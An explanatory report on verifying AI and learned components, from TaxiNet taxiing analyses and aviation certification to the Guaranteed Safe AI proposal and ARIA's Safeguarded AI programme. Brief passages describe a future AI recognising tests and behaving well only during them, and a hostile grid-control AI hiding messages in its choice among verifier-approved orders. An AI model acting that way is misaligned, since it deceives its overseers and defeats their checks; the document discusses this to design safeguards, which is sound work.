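Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoid describing images at all. They replace the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each kind of error. Boeing supplied 11,108 test images with known positions and headings. The researchers sorted the headings into three classes and the positions into five, and counted how often TaxiNet's estimate fell into each class. Their results for headings were:

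| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

For example, TaxiNet's estimate was "left" for 2,139 of the 7,035 images with a straight heading, and 2,139 / 7,035 = 30.4%.

The table, the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion together form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. The researchers gave it to PRISM, a model checker for probabilities, with the question

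P<sub>=?</sub> [ **F** *off taxiway* ],

which asks for the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway at some point in a run of chosen length. The table stays the same size however large the network is, and building it requires only running the network on the images. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for runs of about 30 steps.

### Three mistakes in a row

A short run can be worked out by hand from the published probabilities and part of the table for positions. The controller treats "left" and "far left" alike, and "right" and "far right" alike, so the estimates for each pair are combined here.

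| True position | Estimated centre | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 84.2% | 1.0% | 14.8% |
| Right | 33.9% | 0.1% | 66.0% |
| Far right | 24.0% | 0% | 76.0% |

The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. In the model it needs at least three control steps to leave the taxiway, and the likeliest way is off the right-hand side:

1. The controller turns right when it should go straight. This happens if the estimates are "centre, heading left", "left, heading straight" or "left, heading left". The probability is 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.304 = 0.266. The aircraft is now right of the line and heading right.
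2. The controller goes straight when it should turn left. The estimates that cause this are "centre, heading straight", "left, heading right" and "right, heading left", with probability 0.339 × 0.377 + 0.001 × 0.516 + 0.660 × 0.107 = 0.199. The aircraft is now far right and still heading right.
3. The controller goes straight again, with probability 0.240 × 0.377 + 0.760 × 0.107 = 0.172, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

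The probability of all three is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091. Leaving on the left adds less than 0.0001, so the total is about 0.9%, or one run in 110. No airline would accept that failure rate, and it covers only three steps. Turning too far takes two mistakes. After the first wrong turn, the controller turns right again with probability 0.037, so the probability of both is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

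TaxiNet rarely mistakes positions on one side of the line for positions on the other. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that it does not make this mistake, but their table contains eight cases. Headings are a bigger problem. TaxiNet estimated "left" for 211 of the 1,972 images with a right heading, and these errors account for nearly half the probability in the third step. Network developers usually look at average accuracy, but they can use this calculation to find which errors push the aircraft off the taxiway, and so which images they should add to the training data.

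### Results with a runtime monitor

The researchers also analysed TaxiNet with a runtime monitor that discards doubtful images. The monitor checks values inside the network against rules that a learning program derived from 5,554 other images. One rule, which combines eight conditions on neuron values, matched 755 of those images, and TaxiNet's estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees in every one. If a new image matches a rule, the system takes another image. After ten rejected images in a row, it stops trying and, for example, hands control to the pilot.

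The monitor rejected 17.9% of the 11,108 test images. On the rest, classification accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading. PRISM calculated a lower probability of violating either safety property. In the three-step run, the chance of leaving the taxiway fell from 0.9% to 0.4%. But for aircraft to the right of the line, position accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.8%. The monitor's rules come from examples, so passing them does not prove that an image is safe to use.

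PRISM's calculation is exact for the model it receives, but the entries in the table are estimates. Only 629 images showed the aircraft far to the right on the taxiway, and in 151 of these the estimate was "centre". A standard 95% confidence interval for that probability is

0.24 ± 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 629) = 0.24 ± 0.033.

The tool FACT carries such uncertainties through to the final result, but it could not handle runs of more than three control steps within two hours. To reach three steps, Păsăreanu and colleagues had to leave out every error that never occurred in the tests. An error absent from 629 images could still have a probability of almost 0.5%. In a smaller case that the researchers could compute with and without such errors, leaving them out made little difference.

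### Assuming the worst about the network

The table of errors is unnecessary if the analysis allows any estimate at any moment. Păsăreanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* describes this worst-case variant. A program analyzes the controller and the aircraft's motion without the network and derives the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the estimates that keeps the aircraft within its limits.

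In a coarser model with three positions and three headings, suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and the network wrongly gives a left heading. The controller turns right, so the aircraft is now right of the line and heading right. Nine estimates are possible at the next step, and three of them are acceptable:

- right of the line, heading right
- right of the line, heading straight
- on the line, heading right

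All three acceptable estimates make the controller turn left, and the other six lead to a violation. Two of the three are wrong but harmless, so producing any acceptable estimate is a more useful training target than perfect accuracy.

No verifier can show that TaxiNet always satisfies the assumption, so a runtime monitor checks each estimate and stops the aircraft if one violates it. The monitor has no direct access to the aircraft's true position, but in the model each estimate causes one action and each action leads to one new position. Given the starting point, the monitor can therefore compute each later position from the sequence of estimates.

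This guarantee needs no test images and holds in any weather, as long as the aircraft moves as the model predicts and can stop in time. The aircraft might move differently on an icy taxiway, and the monitor would then have the wrong position for it. A monitor that constantly stops the aircraft would be safe but useless, so *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) adds the monitor to a probabilistic model of TaxiNet. PRISM can then calculate how often the monitor would stop the aircraft, though the result is again a statistical estimate, unlike the safety proof.

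### An image generator as the camera

In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues took the opposite approach and built a mathematical description of the images. They trained a second network, called a generator, to turn a position, a heading and a few numbers representing other variation into a plausible view of the taxiway. Connecting the generator to the steering network produces a single network with only a few inputs, which a verifier can analyse in much the same way as ACAS Xu.

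The researchers proved that the aircraft stays on the taxiway and moves towards its centre for every image the generator can produce. Unlike the table of errors, this analysis includes the steering network, so it can reveal a bad estimate on an image that nobody tested. The proof does not cover images outside the generator's range. To estimate how much it leaves out, the researchers used a statistical check, measuring how well the generator reproduces a set of known images. Păsăreanu objects that methods of this kind either provide no guarantees or do not scale to large networks.

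### ScenicProver: proofs and tests in one argument

TaxiNet's controller relies on a single learned component. Many vehicles have other sensors, some with guarantees from their manufacturers. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such guarantees with proofs and simulated tests, and generates an assurance case with a probability for its top claim.

Their main example is a car with automatic emergency braking that must keep a minimum distance from the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned component, and uses the median of the three values. Each part has a contract:

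| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough | Assumed, from the manufacturer |
| The laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow | Assumed, from the manufacturer |
| The median is accurate if the radar and laser are | Proved in Lean |
| The distance is accurate in all other conditions | Tested in simulation |
| The controller brakes fully if the measured distance is too short | Proved in Lean |
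| The speedometer is accurate | Assumed |
| Full braking slows the car by a given amount | Assumed, with a probability of at least 99% |
| If all this holds, the car keeps its distance | Proved in Lean |

The median in the third row limits the harm the camera can do. Suppose the radar and laser values are both within 1 metre of the true distance. If the camera's value is above or below both, the median is whichever of the two is closer to it. Otherwise, the median is the camera's own value, which lies between them. In every case the median is within 1 metre of the true distance, however wrong the camera is.

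The radar and laser guarantees both apply in 35% of the simulated conditions, so the researchers could use all their tests on the other 65%. Suppose these tests showed that the distance is accurate in at least 93% of the remaining conditions (an invented figure). Over all conditions, the probability of an accurate distance would be at least

0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.93 = 0.9545.

The claim about the brakes adds 1% doubt. Doubts add up here as they do in a deductive assurance argument, so the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 0.9545 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9445. The confidence levels multiply, so if the tests and the claim about the brakes each have 99.9% confidence, the result has 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%.

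After eight hours of testing, Vin and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 94.59% with the sensor guarantees and 91.55% without them. Fifteen minutes with the guarantees gave a better bound than eight hours without them. The car was the same in both analyses, so the improvement depends entirely on the guarantees being true. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. The researchers wrote the car's Lean proofs by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, Claude Code took a few minutes to write proofs of the statements that ScenicProver had generated from the contracts.

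Vin and colleagues simulated the camera by adding a little random noise to the true distance instead of using an actual neural network, whose errors might not resemble that noise. They also leave open how far simulator results apply to a real road. Their formulas assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, which could be false if, for instance, the same weather model affected two sets of tests.

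### When conditions differ from the test data

For their table, Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are a representative sample and that operating conditions do not change. If the images came from sunny days, the 0.9% applies only to sunny days. More images of the same kind would narrow the confidence intervals but not make the figure more relevant to rain.

Even a representative sample can mislead if it mixes different conditions. Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake on 1% of bright images and 19% of dark ones (invented figures), and that three mistakes in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. With equal numbers of bright and dark images, the combined error rate is 10%, and the model predicts

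0.1³ = 0.1%.

But the light does not change at random from one image to the next. On a dark evening all three images are dark, and the true probability is 0.19³, or about 0.7%. The average probability over bright and dark runs is still more than three times the prediction.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this by building separate TaxiNet tables for bright and dark conditions, then analysing sequences such as a bright stretch followed by a dark one. The analysis showed that the aircraft's probability of error depended on the light, which the combined data had hidden. The probability was low when the light stayed bright. The method works only for conditions that somebody has thought to separate.

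The runtime monitor has a similar weakness. In the model, each image is rejected independently of the others, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take this very small probability of giving up as a sign that the mechanism works well. But in fog or with a dirty lens, an image is much more likely to be rejected if the previous one was, so the system could give up far more often than the model predicts.

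Păsăreanu also proposes using an out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike the training data, as another runtime monitor. She says a robustness check on each incoming image could guard against small changes by an attacker, and developers could deliberately sample rare conditions. If the data may not be representative, she suggests treating the result as a minimum requirement, because a system that is unsafe even under average conditions is not ready. These measures reduce the problem, but developers also need evidence that the detector recognises unfamiliar images, and that evidence comes from tests on images somebody chose.

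### The learned component in an assurance case

In an assurance case, "the aircraft leaves the taxiway in at most 0.4% of short runs" would need a side-claim that the airport's conditions match the test data. The absence of night-time images would be a defeater for that side-claim. AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, helps developers to organise this part of a case. It has six stages, each with a ready-made argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation. For TaxiNet they could look like this:

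| AMLAS stage | What Boeing would have to argue |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which hazards the network contributes to, such as leaving the taxiway |
| Safety requirements | How accurate the estimates must be, and in what light and weather |
| Data | The images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| Training | The developers chose and trained a suitable network |
| Verification | The network meets its requirements on images that its developers did not use |
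| Deployment | The network still works in the aircraft, and monitors handle its errors |

The PRISM calculation would help with the second stage, because it shows which errors matter for the aircraft. AMLAS does not supply a probability, and reviewers still have to judge whether, for example, 629 images of an aircraft far to the right are enough.

Formal proof has a clearer role when the inputs have a physical meaning. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a study of formal methods for learned components. Its example is a network that estimates a mechanical bearing's remaining hours of use from measurements of its condition. A worn bearing does not recover, so engineers can require that the estimate never rise as signs of wear increase. They can also require that a small change in the measurements cause only a small change in the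 estimate. Verifiers can check both properties for whole ranges of inputs. Engineers have no similar properties to specify for TaxiNet, because a brighter pixel does not mean that the aircraft is further left.

Even for the bearing, a network could satisfy both properties without being accurate, for example by always estimating 500 hours. Developers therefore still need to check the estimates with tests on real bearings.

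### Aviation rules for machine learning at the end of 2026

The usual certification rules fit neural networks badly. For example, DO-178C's coverage tests reveal little about a network because every input exercises all its neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. EASA's guidance instead calls for "learning assurance", which is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network performs well enough on new data.

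One of its objectives is a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs. For 11,108 independent images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 99% confidence,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √( ln 100 / (2 × 11,108) ),

which is 1.4 percentage points above the measured rate. The limit holds only for images from the same conditions as the tests. EASA (2026) accordingly advises regulators to ask how developers chose their data, what the limits of the intended operating conditions are, and how operators will detect a change in the data after deployment.

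EASA published its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, which would include a TaxiNet that steered under a pilot's supervision. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that also covers systems that operate with no person present.

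The industry's own standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organisations, are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, which covers aircraft and air-traffic systems that use machine learning. In August 2025 they were working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In early December 2026, the responsible committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

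The first edition will cover only networks that developers train on labelled examples and then leave unchanged, a condition TaxiNet would meet. It will also exclude the most critical functions, because the draft goes no higher than level C on aviation's software scale, which runs from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA also will not accept learned components at levels A or B at first. If a hazard analysis put TaxiNet's steering at level B, its makers could not use the standard for it.

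The US Federal Aviation Administration has started from individual applications instead of general rules. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so developers can compare the two outputs on any number of inputs. TaxiNet has no such algorithm for comparison, so somebody has to measure where the aircraft was when the camera took each test image.

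## Guaranteed safe AI: a proposal to extend proof to general AI systems

TaxiNet estimates two numbers, and its makers can measure how far each estimate is from the truth. A general AI system might write software and also plan a hospital's drug deliveries, so nobody can list its tasks in advance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to obtain mathematical guarantees for such systems. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop the network verifier Reluplex.

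Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests will not be enough for powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A future system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers later used better theory to reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

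### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI or one of its outputs meets the specification under the world model.

The certificate can be a proof that the AI never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Verifying ordinary software also involves a model and a specification, but that model usually doesn't cover anything outside the computer. For guaranteed safe AI, the model has to include every effect that matters to the specification, such as what happens to a patient who follows the AI's advice. Dalrymple and colleagues also want society, not only the developers, to decide how much risk the specification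 allows.

They rank the ways of building each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0: none | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: plain language interpreted by an opaque AI | 1–3: tests, from improvised to standardised and randomised |
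| | 2: AI-generated models of cause and effect, tested against scientists' models; 3: such models, fully audited by experts | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logical rules whose terms a neural network interprets; 5: rules written by AI in parts that people audit | 4–7: automated searches for failures, at the upper levels covering every input if they ran forever |
| Strongest | 4: models proved faithful to the laws of physics; 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want, in every context | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has missed; 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero; 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

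Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The proof about the hypothetical insulin pump would reach level 10, because a person can read it in a minute, but its specification is only at level 3. A single system can mix levels, with a precise model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it, for example.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours, without claiming which are likely. The verifier must then show that the AI is safe for every behaviour in the set.

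In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They reason that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. They think physical, digital and social systems can be modelled precisely, so engineers can define "guardrails" around permitted actions and require a proof before each one. Even an AI that nobody understands could supply such proofs, because a small program can check a proof that was very hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, present the approach as one of several that society should develop, and accept that other routes to a guarantee may exist.

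### An AI that proposes actions for a power grid

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that controlling electrical grids would be a good use for it. The example grid below uses invented numbers and greatly simplified physics.

The frequency of a grid rises when power stations supply more than customers use, and falls when they supply less. Suppose it must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Every five minutes, an AI proposes a surplus *u*, the number of megawatts by which generation should exceed forecast demand. The world model is

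*f*′ = *f* + 0.001(*u* − *w*),

where *f* is the frequency now, *f*′ is the frequency five minutes later, and *w* is the amount by which actual demand exceeds the forecast. The model gives no probabilities for *w*. It assumes only that *w* lies between −100 and 100.

A simple backup controller can take over from the AI but needs five minutes to start. During that time generation matches the forecast, so the frequency can drift by another 0.1 hertz. The AI must therefore keep the frequency between 49.6 and 50.4, where the backup can still take over safely. The verifier has to prove

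49.6 ≤ *f* + 0.001(*u* − *w*) ≤ 50.4  for every *w* from −100 to 100.

The two extreme values of *w* cover all the others, so it is enough to check that *f* + 0.001*u* lies between 49.7 and 50.3.

Suppose the frequency is 49.8 and the AI proposes a surplus of 200 megawatts. Then *f* + 0.001*u* is 50.0, and the order goes to the power stations. If the AI proposes 600 megawatts, the result is 50.4 and the verifier rejects the order. That order could not have broken the legal limit within five minutes, but it could have raised the frequency to 50.5, and the frequency could then have reached 50.6 before the backup started. Ammann recommends this kind of design because the verifier has to check only a few steps ahead, and because "the backup can still take over" is easier to specify than safety in general.

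The proof concerns the order under the world model and implies nothing about the AI, which could be faulty or hostile. DARPA's researchers had reasoned the same way about their drone's Linux system, which they assumed an attacker controlled.

The grid can still fail even if the certificate is correct. If a power station breaks down and the grid loses 1,000 megawatts, the approved order leaves the frequency at 49.0, because the model did not allow for such a loss. A runtime monitor could detect the error, since the model permits only frequencies between 49.9 and 50.1 after that order. It could then switch to the backup, but the backup's guarantee assumes the same limits on *w*. The specification also does not prevent the AI from creating a surplus by disconnecting a hospital.

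A hostile AI might also hide a message in its choice among safe orders. At 49.8 hertz, every whole number of megawatts from −100 to 500 passes, so the AI has 601 choices and can send about nine bits (log₂ 601) every five minutes. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only acceptable one. If the specification demanded the order that aims at exactly 50 hertz, the AI could only propose 200 megawatts or refuse to answer, which would convey at most one bit.

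On a real grid, thousands of components interact, and a neural network might be the controller. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, acknowledges that a direct proof of stability may then be out of reach. It suggests looking for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If a controller halves the grid's distance from 50 hertz each time, then

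*V* = (*f* − 50)²

falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so the frequency must approach 50. For a complicated system, engineers could train a second neural network to act as *V*. Checking that *V* always falls is much cheaper than finding it, but the checker then has to reason about neural networks, with the limits on size and type of operation that the ACAS Xu verifiers face.

### Guarantees about language models themselves

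An operator who checks each order does not need a proof about the language model that proposed it. But a chatbot's output is text, and whether its advice is harmful depends on who follows it and how. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but this would need a reliable way to read a network's beliefs, which they describe as difficult. Ammann does not regard the approach as promising for safe chatbots.

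Size is a further obstacle. Even the winner of the 2026 verification competition could not prove or disprove every property tested on two small transformers, and language models are vastly larger transformers. A proof of robustness, for example that the answer stays the same when one word of the question changes, would also reveal little about whether the model could cause harm.

Another approach is to extract what a network has learned and verify that. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated tool that analyzed a small network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program for the method it found. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof applies to the Python program, so it helps only if engineers replace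 the network with the program or separately show that the two always agree. Most of what people ask of a language model also lacks the exact specification that addition has.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of the proposal so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started it in 2024, and Ammann later succeeded him as director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let a powerful AI act only when its output came with a certificate.

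ARIA's *Funded projects* describes three parts. In the first, 22 theory projects and several other teams would create a common language for world models, specifications and certificates. In the second, a non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to train AI to use these tools. In the third, teams would apply the gatekeeper to areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams took on the third part.

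In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Commercial AI would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway, so ARIA moved the £18 million to the first part, the tools.

ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though it let the existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false. ARIA therefore saw more value in protecting software from such AI than in demonstrating a safer way to deploy it.

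By early December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes how the teams will work in eight-week sprints, with independent attackers testing each sprint's results. This is similar to how DARPA tested its drone and helicopter, and it should produce better evidence than proofs alone.

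The results so far are mostly tools and groundwork. One team, which works on drug supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. It is now building and testing systems with companies. This preparation is useful, but an AI whose decisions come with certificates would be a much stronger test of the proposal. A later version of ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that several of the theory projects had ended by September, and the programme is due to end in 2027.

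Power grids are still a possible later application of the programme. In 2025 Dalrymple favoured a different first demonstration, a verified firewall for the internet connections that grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. Such a firewall would protect a grid without requiring a model of electricity demand.

### Can a world model be both true and useful?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* sets out the most detailed case against the proposal. His first objection is that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, where harm happens. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of that risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure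 rate only to about 40%. Despite heavy investment, self-driving cars also come with no proof that they will not crash.

Ammann replies that a world model can be inexact and still true. It has to allow everything the real system can do, and may allow more. The limit on *w* in the grid example works this way, since it holds whatever the exact demand is.

Such caution has a price. Suppose the engineers allow forecast errors of up to *W* megawatts instead of 100. The possible frequencies after an order then span 0.002*W* hertz. The range from which the backup can take over shrinks to 1 − 0.002*W*, because the frequency can also drift further while the backup starts. An order can pass only if

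0.002*W* ≤ 1 − 0.002*W*,  so *W* ≤ 250.

If the engineers account for the possible loss of a 1,000-megawatt power station, the verifier rejects every order. A better proof could not help, so they would have to add faster reserves to the grid.

Critics doubt that anyone can find a model between these extremes for most of the dangers that matter. In a comment on Ammann's post, one reader calls the idea that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". In another comment, a reader asks how one would model human psychology in this way. A model that allowed a person to react to a message in any way would include every real reaction, but no message would then pass verification.

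Ammann largely concedes this point. The approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, but not problems that depend on what one individual does. It can still handle the behaviour of large groups, since the total demand of a million households is fairly predictable even though nobody knows when a particular household will switch on its oven.

### Guarantees with a probability

Dickson also accuses the proposal's supporters of promising failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replies that the specification can contain a probability. A certificate could show that the chance of a blackout is at most one in a million. Dickson accepts that estimates would be more reasonable, but argues that a machine with a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is much less reassuring than one that cannot make it.

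Uncertainty about the world model also accumulates. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If ε is one in 10,000 for the grid, the guaranteed probability of surviving a day of 288 five-minute steps is 0.9999<sup>288</sup>, or about 97%. Over a year of 105,120 steps, it falls to less than one in 30,000. The grid might well survive the year, but the proof would give almost no reason to expect it.

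Dickson thinks guarantees will last only for short periods, and this calculation supports him. Ammann answers that short guarantees can be enough if the verifier checks a new plan before the old one expires and a backup takes over when no plan passes. But the new checks do not make the model more accurate, so over a year, safety would depend heavily on the monitor detecting errors in the model in time for the backup to act.

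### Viruses, misinformation and missing data

The disagreement is sharpest about biology. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI that checks DNA sequences before a machine makes them, and verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

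Even a perfect simulation would need accurate starting data. A team at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics, so researchers would have to infer them from observations and allow for the uncertainty.

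Ammann proposes a narrower check that avoids the full simulation. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it, so a verifier could pair each protein encoded by the virus's genes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that it is too hard at present. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

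In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may shorten that considerably, but the proofs of 2026 were about software and mathematics, so they don't answer this objection.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a much easier version, a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, engineers need only prove that the machine correctly compares every order with the list. Such a machine would be useful, but it would not stop a new virus missing from the list.

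Some harms, such as Dickson's example of misinformation, are difficult to specify. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, but a rule against false statements would miss it. Ammann replies that engineers can often specify a safe region, such as a range of frequencies, without defining harm in general. The specification is also open to inspection, so outsiders can challenge it. Neither reply helps much with chatbots, because nobody can specify a safe region for everything people might say or do in response.

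Finally, users need to know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser would know that its circuits match the ones in the proof, or how a chatbot's user would know which system is answering over the internet. Ammann suggests combining certificates with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Remote attestation is a step in this direction, but the proof for VRASED, a remote attestation system, assumed that attackers would not tamper with the hardware, and researchers later broke some of the system's proved properties.

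### Has AI made the modelling easier?

Dickson already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He predicted that major help with models and specifications, which he considers the harder part, would come only with superintelligent AI, which would be too late. The proofs that Anthropic published about 123 libraries are consistent with this prediction, because the harnesses already supplied most of the specification.

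Other work from 2026 weakens his prediction, at least for software, because it describes a case where AI wrote both the model and the proofs without being superintelligent. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits prepared to review the Miden virtual machine, which runs programs and produces cryptographic proofs of the results. Over six months, AI agents built several analysis tools, a formal model of the machine in Lean, and 95 machine-checked proofs about its core library. The tools exposed a fault that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds.

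A virtual machine is an unusually favourable case because people designed it and its instructions have exact effects. A model of the human immune system, which nobody designed, has to come from experiments. AI can propose such a model quickly, but somebody still has to check whether it is true. Ammann also expects specifications and assumptions to remain hard to get right, even for software.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but objects that restricting AI to such work, in place of generally capable systems, would be uncompetitive. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI whose operators agree to use one, and operators who don't can offer a faster and more flexible product. ARIA's original plan depended on governments and companies agreeing to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Events in 2026 strengthened the objection. In May, Ammann wrote that timely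 international agreement on this had become less likely, and gave that as a reason for the programme's turn towards making society more resilient.
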